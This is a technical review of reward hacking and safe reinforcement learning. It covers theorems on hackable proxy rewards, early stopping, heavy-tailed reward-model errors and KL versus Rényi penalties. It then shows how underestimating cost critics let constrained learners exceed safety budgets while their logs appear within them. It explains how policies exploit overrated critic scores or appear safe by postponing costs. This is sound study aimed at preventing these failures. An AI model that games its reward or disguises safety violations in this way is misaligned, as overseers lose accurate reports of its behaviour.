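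If an agent can pick a policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it throughout, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, provided neither is constant. One policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. Suppose a third policy's return were 30% of the way from worst to best under the proxy but 50% of the way under the true reward. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.4 and the worst one otherwise would beat the third policy on the proxy and lose to it on the true reward, which contradicts unhackability. A similar mixture rules out any other mismatch, so every policy must sit at the same percentage on both scales.

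The theorem still applies when we consider only good policies. It covers the set of all policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, and also the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies is finite, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, although their statement lacked a minor condition that later work supplied. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the extreme case of a set containing only the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. A guarantee for this set compares the end point of training with the reference policy but doesn't cover the policies in between. Policy-gradient learners adjust probabilities continuously, so results for finite sets rarely cover every policy they can reach.

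### Gradients that point in different directions

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that have the right reward function but a wrong model of the environment. Its main result covers errors in both the reward function and the model. It concerns two value functions, each of which gives the return of every policy in some finite Markov decision process. If neither function is constant and the two don't put the policies in the same order, then any set of policies with an open subset contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite order.

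The earlier proof relied on the return being linear in the rewards. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the new proof compares gradients instead.

A policy with two adjustable numbers can be pictured as a point on a map. In this example, the true return at that point rises fastest due east, and the estimated return rises fastest 10 degrees north of east. A small step raises a return if its direction is less than 90 degrees from that return's gradient, and lowers it if the angle is larger. A small step 5 degrees west of due north is 95 degrees from the true return's gradient and 85 degrees from the estimate's, so it lowers the true return and raises the estimate. The policies before and after the step are therefore a misranked pair.

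The wedge of such directions is as wide as the angle between the two gradients, so it disappears only if the gradients point the same way. If they do so at every point, the two functions have the same contour lines and rank all policies alike. Alignment throughout one small region is enough to ensure this, because the return in a finite process is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Two such functions can't have gradients that point the same way throughout one region but in different directions elsewhere.

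The same picture shows why the theorem doesn't predict over-optimisation. A learner that follows the estimate's gradient moves 10 degrees north of east, well away from the wedge, and the true return rises at 98% of its fastest possible rate. A misranked pair of policies exists nearby, but training doesn't move from the better one to the worse one.

In the driving task, for example, the surrogate ranks some distant policies in the wrong order, but a clipped learner collects new data before it reaches them.

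Skalse and colleagues make the same point when they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so a reward function also counts as hackable if some policy has a low proxy return and a high true return, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find that policy. In their example, an agent that learns to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change along the way, but the existence of a policy that does would make its reward function hackable.

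The 2026 theorem doesn't apply directly to learned critics either, because a critic's output need not be the return in any Markov decision process. The local part of the argument still applies, because it requires only two smooth functions of the policy's parameters whose gradients differ in direction at some point.

For finite sets of policies, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports a more pessimistic result than the one for rewards, since a safe but imperfect model is not guaranteed to exist. However, the counterexample uses three policies that every possible model of the environment ranks in the same order, so all the models are equivalent and none is exploitable.

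More useful in practice is a limit on how badly a model can misrank two policies. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most $\delta$, whatever the state and action. With $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, a policy's return under the model differs from its true return by at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

Therefore, if one policy's return exceeds another's by more than $B$ under the model, it can't fall short by more than $B$ in reality. For $\delta=0.01$, $B$ is 0.83 at $\gamma=0.9$, where returns can reach 10, and 49.7 at $\gamma=0.99$, where they can reach 100. A worst-case environment reaches this limit. The condition must also hold for actions outside the model's training data, where developers usually can't be sure that it does.

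### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the path an optimiser takes. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of the occupancy measure. In a finite process, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners.

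A linear function changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so if the optimiser could keep moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the true return would either rise or fall the whole way. But the optimiser eventually reaches a face of the polytope and has to move along it in a new direction, where the true return may fall.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how this happens. The proxy return rises fastest due north, and the true return rises fastest to either the north-east or the north-west. The path first goes north through the interior, then along a wall that runs 60 degrees north of west, and finally along one that runs 30 degrees north of west. The table shows how much each return changes per unit of distance.

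| Part of the path | Proxy return | True return, if best to the north-east | True return, if best to the north-west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | +1.00 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Steep wall | +0.87 | +0.26 | +0.97 |
| Shallow wall | +0.50 | −0.26 | +0.97 |

If the true return is highest to the north-east, it rises over the first two parts of the path and falls over the third, while the proxy rises throughout. Karwowski and colleagues note that the proxy gains less per unit of distance further along such a path, so the true return is more likely to fall the longer optimisation continues.

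Their early-stopping rule uses this fact. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. Write $\eta_i$ for the occupancy measure of the $i$-th policy and $R$ for the list of proxy rewards, projected onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary. Training stops at the first policy for which the next step would give

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R\|$$

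Until then, the true return can't have fallen for any true reward within the angle $\theta$. In the example, $\sin 45°$ is 0.71, so the learner stops before the shallow wall. Stopping there is right if the true return is best to the north-east. If it is best to the north-west, stopping forfeits a gain of 0.97 per unit of distance, and the learner has no information to distinguish the two cases.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this account on grid worlds, random processes with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped tasks. They sampled pairs of random reward functions and blended them to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The experiments used exact planning, so they isolate the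 effect of a wrong reward function and leave out the changing errors of a learned critic.

The guarantee depends on the bound $\theta$. If the real angle is larger, the true return may fall as far as it would without the rule. The guarantee still holds if the optimiser doesn't follow the steepest path, though the rule may then stop at a worse point. The rule also requires occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

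John Wentworth, commenting on the blog post that introduced *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that real proxies usually fail because they break down in new situations, as when a reward for dead snakes led people to farm snakes, and rarely because they are slightly wrong everywhere. One reply explains that the angle between two rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, so the rewards can agree closely on the states a policy visits and still be far apart by this measure. An angle estimated from the current policy's data could therefore be much too small, and the rule would then stop training too late. Another commenter doubts that training a language model resembles steepest ascent over occupancy measures, which would limit what the geometry can explain there.

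### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers who train language models against a learned reward commonly subtract a penalty $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The penalty should keep the policy close to text on which the reward is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's effect depends on how often the starting model produces answers with extreme reward errors.

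The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. Suppose this probability is $e^{-t}$ in a light-tailed case and $e^{-\sqrt t}$ in a heavy-tailed one. For a given large $t$, a new policy raises the probability to $10/t$ but otherwise imitates the starting model. These rare errors then add at least 10 to the average proxy reward. The table gives the new policy's divergence from the starting model in each case.

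| $t$ | Share of answers with an error above $t$ | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.092 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0099 | 977 |

With a light tail, the gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 however the policy achieves it. With a heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors become rarer and larger. The policy in the last row gives the same kind of answer as the starting model 99.999% of the time, so it is no more useful, yet its average proxy reward is much higher.

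Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed proxy reward, with arbitrarily high proxy return and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the error and the true reward are instead light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

As with the theorems on misranked policies, the existence of such policies doesn't mean that training finds them. The answers in the last row have a probability of $e^{-1000}$ under the starting model, so a learner that only sees its own samples would never come across one by chance. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They also note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. The usual reward of 0 or 1 from an answer checker is bounded.

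Their measurements found no clear sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. When Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of about 13. They tested only one small and one medium-sized reward model, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

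Light tails don't always prevent over-optimisation either. The guarantee requires errors to be independent of the true reward, an assumption Kwa and colleagues consider unrealistic, and the 2026 frozen critic's errors depended on answer length.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ over the new policy's answers. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so a few answers with enormous ratios can dominate it. In the table, this Rényi divergence rises to 977 while the KL divergence falls to 0.0099.

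Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this kind of divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy tails that includes $e^{-\sqrt t}$. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy and the reference reward in better agreement than a KL penalty did. They used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward, so the experiments show that the remedy works when the problem is present, but not how common the problem is.

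### Must a critic withstand adversarial inputs?

Alignment theorists disagree about how robust a learned evaluator has to be. Some think that if a powerful optimiser is maximising an evaluator's scores, those scores must be sensible even for inputs that seem designed to fool the evaluator, because the optimiser will search for such inputs.

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* describes an agent to which this would apply. An actor proposes a reply, a world model predicts the user's reaction, and a critic scores the predicted reaction. If the score is too low, the actor looks for a better reply. The critic's scores then determine what the agent pursues, including in situations that nobody could safely test.

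The post argues that such a critic may learn to assign higher value to replies the user believes than to honest ones, because human raters sometimes reward falsehoods they don't notice. This is a thought experiment without data, and the post states that current language models don't work this way.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and others reply that an actor need not predict its critic's output or try to raise it. In actor-critic training, the critic's outputs change the actor's parameters, and the actor then acts on the tendencies those changes produced. If the agent never entered a situation that the critic overrates, no update has rewarded it for going there. Turner also considers it a design mistake to search all possible plans for the one with the highest score, because the agent then has to keep its own search from exploiting its evaluator's errors. Opponents answer that nobody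 knows how to exclude only the harmful plans, and that an actor trained on a critic's outputs will absorb some of the critic's errors.

The two sides are partly talking about different algorithms. The straight-line critic from the earlier example helps show the difference. It learned from actions between 0 and 1, and it overrates every action above 1, up to the limit of 3.

With sampled policy gradients, as in A2C and PPO, the critic's error at 3 has no effect while all the agent's actions lie between 0 and 1, so Turner's argument holds. But the critic also gives higher scores to actions close to 1, and as the policy shifts towards them, some samples land at 1.1. If the advantage estimates include real rewards, those rewards show that the critic is wrong. If the critic is the only source of reward, 1.1 scores better than 1, and the policy can move to 3 in small steps.

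In the frozen-critic experiment, a language model policy reached overrated answers through repeated selection among its own samples, without needing to represent the critic or seek high scores. A policy would probably not reach an overrated action if a wide range of low-scoring actions separated it from the policy's current behaviour.

When the actor differentiates through the critic, as in DDPG and SAC, the agent no longer has to visit an overrated situation before exploiting it, because the critic's gradient can lead the actor to actions it has never tried. This seems to have happened in the experiments with gradient-guided robot actions. The actor still doesn't need a goal concerning the critic. It is mostly exposed to errors near its current actions, because gradient steps can stop at a nearby peak in the critic's estimates and miss a higher one elsewhere.

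The first side's description fits an agent that searches over plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. Such an agent picks action 3 immediately, and it would also find an isolated peak that gradient steps would miss. A single badly overrated plan is enough to cause a failure if the search finds it.

The critic therefore needs to be more robust when the agent searches more widely. An error that affects one action in a billion hardly matters if the agent only picks the best of 16 samples, but it could determine what the agent does if the search covers billions of plans.

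## How does a cost estimate steer a constrained learner?

A reward critic that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because the policy gradient uses only differences between actions. A learner with a safety limit also needs an estimate of its policy's total cost, so a constant error in that estimate matters.

### A budget for cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c_t$ to the reward at each step, for example 1 when a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The policy's true cost is the expected discounted sum

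$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

The learner looks for the policy with the highest true return among those with $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the safety budget.

This budget limits the average cost per episode, so with $d=25$ a policy may incur a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists two alternatives. One limits the average cost per step, and the other requires the total cost to stay under the limit with at least a given probability.

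*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows that a strict enough limit on expected cost can also guarantee a minimum probability of staying safe. If a robot takes at most 0.05 steps per episode outside its safe region on average, at least 95% of its episodes contain no unsafe step. Such a limit requires a very accurate cost estimate, since an underestimate of 0.05 would double the average number of unsafe steps that the learner allows.

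### The multiplier as a price

Many constrained learners fold the budget into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the weight on cost. The actor changes the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$, and a second update adjusts the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

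*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. Suppose a shortcut raises the return by 2 and the cost by 0.5. At $\lambda=3$ the shortcut is worth taking, because $2-3\times0.5=0.5$, but at $\lambda=5$ it isn't, because $2-5\times0.5=-0.5$. The multiplier rises while the policy's cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

A fixed weight on cost is hard to choose in advance. *Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a test in which a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. The robot incurred massive costs when the weight was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

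Paternain and colleagues prove that, in principle, learning the Lagrange multiplier barely changes the best achievable value. If the policy class is rich enough, the best value of the Lagrangian problem comes arbitrarily close to that of the original constrained problem.

### An underestimate of 8

The learner does not know $J_C$, so it may use a cost critic, whose estimates can enter both the actor's update and the multiplier's update. In the actor's update, the learner replaces the usual advantage with $A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)$, where the cost advantage $A_C$ is how much more an action costs than the policy's average action in that state. This update depends only on differences between actions, so an error that is the same for every action cancels. In the multiplier's update, the learner compares the estimated cost itself with $d$, so that error remains in full.

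Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 30 and the critic's estimate is 22. The multiplier should rise by $5\eta$ but instead falls by $3\eta$, so the learner penalises cost less even though the policy is over budget.

For example, a delivery robot might save time by driving close to obstacles. Its best policy with a true cost of $c$ earns a return of $100c-c^2$. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the actor chooses $c=50-\lambda/2$. We set $\eta=1$, start at $\lambda=40$, and assume the critic always underestimates the cost by 8. The table compares this learner with one that updates the multiplier from the true cost.

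| Multiplier updates | $\lambda$, using the critic | True cost | Estimated cost | $\lambda$, using the true cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 22 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 37 | 31.5 | 23.5 | 45 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Settled | 34 | 33 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The first learner settles at a true cost of 33, while its training log shows a cost of exactly 25. Its return of 2,211 looks better than the 1,875 of the learner that keeps to the budget.

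In this run, the actor found the best trade-off between reward and cost at every multiplier, because the critic's error was the same for all actions. But the critic underestimated the cost by 8, so the actor was trained to satisfy $J_C-8\le 25$, which is the same condition as $J_C\le 33$. If the critic had overestimated the cost by 8, the robot would have settled at a cost of 17, which is safe but yields a reward of only 1,411.

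The true cost reaches 33 only if taking more risk still increases the return. If the policy with the highest return had a true cost of 31, the multiplier would fall to zero and the robot's true cost would stay at 31.

### Measuring the cost of whole episodes

The learner can avoid the offset by running the policy and comparing the average total cost of whole episodes with the budget, as many algorithms do. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use sampled episode costs to update the multiplier. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes this practice as standard for PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained version of PPO. The cost critic then affects only the actor.

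Off-policy learners can also update the multiplier from fresh episodes if they still act in the environment. In *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) train their critics on replayed data but update the multiplier from the ten most recent completed episodes. A learner with only a fixed dataset has no fresh episodes and must rely on an estimate.

Measured costs are noisy. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the average of ten episodes has a standard error of about 6. Some updates will therefore move the multiplier in the wrong direction, but these errors largely cancel over time, whereas a constant offset in a critic's estimates pushes every update in the same direction.

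A measured multiplier can also compensate for some errors in the cost differences that the actor uses. If the critic estimates every difference at half its true size, the actor gives cost too little weight and the measured cost exceeds the budget. The multiplier then rises until it is twice what it would be with an accurate critic, which restores the correct trade-off. This fails if the critic gets the sign wrong and assigns lower costs to more dangerous actions. A higher multiplier then makes the policy more dangerous, which raises the measured cost and pushes the multiplier higher still.

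Even accurate cost estimates don't prevent temporary violations. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late and is still high after the cost has dropped back to the budget. Stooke and colleagues compare it to an integral controller, which corrects a machine according to its accumulated error and tends to overshoot. They saw oscillating costs or slow overshoots in most of their test environments. Their remedy adds terms for the current violation and for how fast the cost is rising. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses the same delay with an extra correction to the policy that acts as soon as the cost exceeds the budget.

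A cost that swings around the budget is therefore weak evidence of a biased critic. The evidence is much stronger if the average cost stays above the budget while the critic's estimate is within it.

### Why cost critics tend to be too low

The underestimate of 8 was an assumption, but the selection effect that inflates reward estimates is a reason to expect errors in this direction. An actor that avoids cost tends to pick actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

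Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, both make this argument. If the errors $\epsilon$ average zero for each action, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon(a)\big)\Big]\le\min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

However, a constrained actor usually maximises the estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated cost, rather than minimising cost alone, so it selects for errors in both estimates. The larger the multiplier $\lambda$, the more errors in the cost estimate influence the selection. The table shows this effect for three actions with the same true reward and the same true cost, where the errors in each estimate are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation one.

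| Multiplier | Average error in the chosen action's cost | Average error in its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.85 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | +0.84 |
| 1 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| 10 | −0.84 | +0.08 |

The cost bias disappears when the multiplier is zero and grows as the actor is optimised more strongly to reduce cost. This fits the claim by Gao, Ding and colleagues that underestimation is worst during violations, when training focuses on cost.

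If each backup underestimates the cost by 0.08 and bootstrapping compounds this bias, the estimate settles about 8 below the true cost at $\gamma=0.99$. This extreme case assumes that the actions are equally good and that every backup has new errors. Under these assumptions, a multiplier of only 0.1 is enough to produce the offset in the robot example.

Gao, Ding and colleagues adapt the TD3 proof from reward to cost for actors that follow a critic's gradient. Their version applies while the policy is over budget and the update only lowers the estimated cost. Like the original proof, it requires a small step and assumes part of its result. It assumes that the critic doesn't, on average, overestimate the cost of the policy that the true gradient would have produced, so it doesn't cover a critic whose cost estimates start out too high.

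The argument is also weaker for on-policy learners such as PPO-Lagrangian. Their cost critic learns from actions the policy took, and its targets contain no minimum over actions. If such a critic underestimates cost, selection may not be the main cause. For example, the critic could lag behind a policy that is becoming more dangerous.

### Are reward errors harmless if the ranking is right?

Wu and colleagues argue that errors in cost harm a constrained learner much more than errors in reward. They write that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still help, as long as they rank the actions correctly. But the learner has to compare the cost estimate with a fixed threshold, so even a slight error can lead to a completely wrong multiplier.

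They are right that the best multiplier for a given estimate is infinite if the estimate is over the budget and zero if it is under. But a learner that moves the multiplier in small steps doesn't jump between these extremes, so a slight error in the estimate need not do much damage. In the robot example, an underestimate of 0.1 raises the final cost by only 0.1.

The claim about reward is too generous, because the Lagrangian weighs reward against cost by size. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the robot can choose between two routes:

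| Route | True reward | Cost | True score | Estimated reward | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Slow | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The reward critic ranks the routes correctly but understates the difference between them, and the robot takes the wrong one.

If the critic's estimates of reward differences are all off by the same factor, the multiplier can compensate. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but requires a multiplier ten times as large. The policy can exceed its budget while the multiplier adjusts. If the delivery robot has settled at a cost of 25 and its critic suddenly doubles all reward estimates, the cost jumps to 37.5 and returns to 25 only once the multiplier has risen from 50 to 100.

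Stooke and colleagues tested this sensitivity by multiplying the rewards of a simple navigation task by 0.1 and by 10. With the same controller settings, the learning curves differed greatly. They became nearly identical once the learner rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient.

No single multiplier can correct reward errors that vary between actions, as in the table. If measured costs set the multiplier, these errors mostly lower the return, because the multiplier still responds to any violation. Reward and cost critics really differ when the error is constant. A constant error in the reward critic has no effect on the learner, but one in the cost critic shifts the budget if the learner uses that critic to set the multiplier.

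### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the budget into a trust-region update like TRPO's. It maximises the reward surrogate subject to a limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence and to

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\sum_s d^{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\;\le\;d$$

The first term is the current policy's cost, which the learner measures from its episodes. The second is a prediction of how much the cost will change, computed from the cost critic's advantages. It is the same surrogate used for reward, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages.

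One update proceeds as follows:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Estimate how changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
3. Find the change with the most predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within budget and the policy inside the trust region.
4. Shrink the step if the sampled estimates show that it breaks a limit.

If no allowed step would bring the cost within the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to lower the cost. It also computes a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one, so the multiplier can't lag behind.

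In the 25/30/22 example, CPO starts from the measured cost of 30 and needs a predicted change of −5. The critic's constant offset has no effect, but errors in the predicted change do. If the prediction is always 2 too low, perhaps because the update favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, the policy settles at a cost of 27. If the critic instead predicts changes at half their true size, an update from 27 that is predicted to cut the cost by 2 actually cuts it by 4, to 23. The next update then allows a predicted rise of 2, but the cost actually rises by 4 and returns to 27. Both examples assume that the trust region is large enough for these steps.

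*Constrained Policy Optimization* also proves a limit on the cost after one update, if the update satisfies the constraint above:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The last term allows for the change in state visits, which the surrogate ignores. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, it is

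$$\frac{0.1414\times 0.99\times 1}{0.0001}\approx 1{,}400$$

A policy with a budget of 25 could therefore have a discounted cost of up to 1,425 under the theorem. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out no policy. For the bound to guarantee an excess of at most 1, the KL limit would have to be about $5\times10^{-9}$, roughly two million times smaller.

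The bound also assumes that the current cost and the cost advantages are exact, so it doesn't account for critic error. CPO still kept costs close to the limit in its original tests, probably more because it took small steps and measured the cost afresh before each one than because of the guarantee.

### A discounted critic and an undiscounted budget

The formal definition discounts cost, but developers often want to limit the plain total for an episode, such as 25 collisions in 1,000 steps. Cost critics usually predict discounted sums, because discounting keeps bootstrapping stable, so the two numbers are on different scales. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same total cost of 25 can look very different to a critic at the start of the episode:

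| When the cost occurs | Total cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 1,000 steps | 25 | 2.5 |
| All at step 10 | 25 | 22.6 |
| All at step 500 | 25 | 0.16 |

A learner that compared the discounted estimate directly with the budget of 25 would accept about 250 evenly spread collisions. Li, Kim and Herbert convert the budget to the critic's scale:

$$h=\frac{1-\gamma^H}{(1-\gamma)H}\,d$$

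where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For $H=1{,}000$ this gives $h=2.5$, which is right if the cost is spread evenly. They call the conversion a calibration of scale and don't claim that it estimates the remaining budget. A cost of 380 at step 500 would still pass the converted limit, so a learner that relied on it could appear safe by postponing its collisions.

Paternain and colleagues describe discounted and undiscounted totals as equivalent when an episode has a random length, with the same probability $\gamma$ of continuing after every step. At $\gamma=0.99$ such episodes last about 100 steps on average, a poor match for a task that always runs for 1,000.

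Stooke and colleagues avoid the problem in the multiplier by updating it with the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, but a mismatch can remain in the actor's update. If the critic uses a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 200 steps after an action counts for only 13% of an immediate one. If late collisions keep the measured cost over budget, the multiplier rises and increases the weight on all costs. The policy may then become overcautious about nearby obstacles while doing little about distant ones.

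The algorithm of Li, Kim and Herbert also shows that a constant offset in the critic can affect the actor even when the multiplier comes from measured episodes. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the linear penalty on cost with a partly quadratic one to reduce oscillation. The weight on an action's cost is no longer $\lambda$ but

$$\rho\,\max\big(0,\;\hat Q_C(s,a)-h+\lambda/\rho\big)$$

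where $\rho$ sets the strength of the quadratic part. This weight depends on the level of the critic's estimate. With $\rho=0.1$, $h=2.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, an action with an estimated cost of 2.5 gets a weight of 0.2. If the critic underestimates that cost by 2, the weight is zero and the actor ignores the cost of the action entirely. The multiplier can correct this by rising to 0.4, which brings the weight back to 0.2, but it rises only after the robot has completed episodes that exceed the budget.

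## Have wrong cost estimates caused learners to exceed their budgets?

In two studies, learners whose critics underestimated cost also exceeded their safety budgets, and in both, raising the estimates reduced the violations. The evidence that the underestimates caused the violations is fairly strong for learners that set the Lagrange multiplier from a critic's estimate. It is weaker for learners that set it from measured cost, because they also exceed their budgets.

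### Underestimated cost in SAC-Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues examined SAC-Lagrangian, the constrained version of SAC. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared it with the critic's estimate. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy did poorly at staying within its budget. They plotted the gap but did not give its size.

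They do not say which states the critic's estimates came from, and this can matter. Suppose a policy incurs cost at a steady rate over 1,000 steps, with $\gamma=0.99$, and the critic correctly predicts the remaining discounted cost at each step. The average of its predictions over the episode is then about 10% below the discounted cost measured from the start. Such a mismatch could add to the gap, but it is too small to explain a severe one.

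An underestimate of cost can directly shift the budget in this kind of learner. Wu and colleagues' pseudocode for their SAC-based algorithm updates the multiplier using the cost critics' average estimate over a batch from the replay buffer.

The replay buffer is a second source of error because it holds states and actions from older policies. Suppose 80% of a batch comes from older, safer policies and has an expected future cost of 20, while the rest comes from the current policy and has an expected future cost of 40. The average is 24, which is below a budget of 25, so the multiplier falls even though every estimate is exact.

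### Raising the estimate with several critics

To counter the underestimates, Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. The learner then uses an upper confidence bound, the average estimate plus a multiple of the critics' disagreement:

$$\hat Q_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,\hat Q_C^i(s,a)+k\cdot\text{sd}_i\,\hat Q_C^i(s,a)$$

Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 30, and six critics estimate 18, 20, 22, 22, 24 and 26. Their mean is 22 and their standard deviation is 2.6. Adding two standard deviations to the mean ($k=2$) gives a bound of 27.2, so the multiplier rises, as it should. Adding half a standard deviation ($k=0.5$) gives a bound of 23.3, so the multiplier still falls. If all six critics estimated 22, the bound would be 22 for any $k$ and the multiplier would fall.

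On the two example tasks, adding this bound with $k=2$ turned the underestimates into overestimates and reduced the policy's cost. But it also made the policy cautious, which can lower the reward.

The second part of the remedy is an augmented Lagrangian like that of Li, Kim and Herbert, except that the weight on cost depends on the bound's average over a batch instead of on each action's estimate. A parameter $c$ sets how strongly the weight responds to the gap between this average and the budget before the multiplier has changed. With $\lambda=5$ and $c=10$, an average 0.2 above the budget gives a weight of 7, and an average 0.2 below it gives 3. This damps the swings that a slow multiplier causes. As the policy settles, its data become more uniform, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the extra safety margin shrinks.

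Wu and colleagues call the combined method Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). They tested it with six random seeds on two groups of simulated tasks. In one, a robot has to press the right button or push a box to a goal while avoiding obstacles. In the other, MuJoCo robots run with their speed as the cost, and the budget is half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million steps. CAL had far fewer violations during training than three other off-policy methods and earned more reward from the same small amount of data. One of the three was SAC with Stooke and colleagues' controller, which corrects the multiplier's delay.

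Two ablations help to separate the causes of the violations:

- **Without the disagreement term** ($k=0$), violations became much more frequent. On two of the button tasks, the policy never settled within its budget.
- **Without the augmented Lagrangian** ($c=0$), costs and rewards swung severely, which hurt both safety and reward.

The first result is the study's best evidence that underestimation caused violations, because the networks, the data and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. The second result shows that the multiplier's behaviour can cause violations even when the learner deliberately raises its cost estimates.

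Critics that lag behind a changing policy could also produce this pattern. If a policy becomes more dangerous and the critic's estimates are slow to adjust, the critic underestimates the cost partly because the cost is rising. More critic training should help in that case. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues raised the number of network updates per environment step to 10 and 20. The other methods earned more reward but did not stay within their budgets any better, which counts against simple undertraining as the explanation. However, the actor also received more updates, so the policy still changed just as much between critic updates.

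### An extra cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues looked for the same error in two other learners, CPO and PID Lagrangian (which uses the controller of Stooke and colleagues). They compared the critics' estimates for various states with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were consistently too low in several environments. Again, the study shows the gap only in plots.

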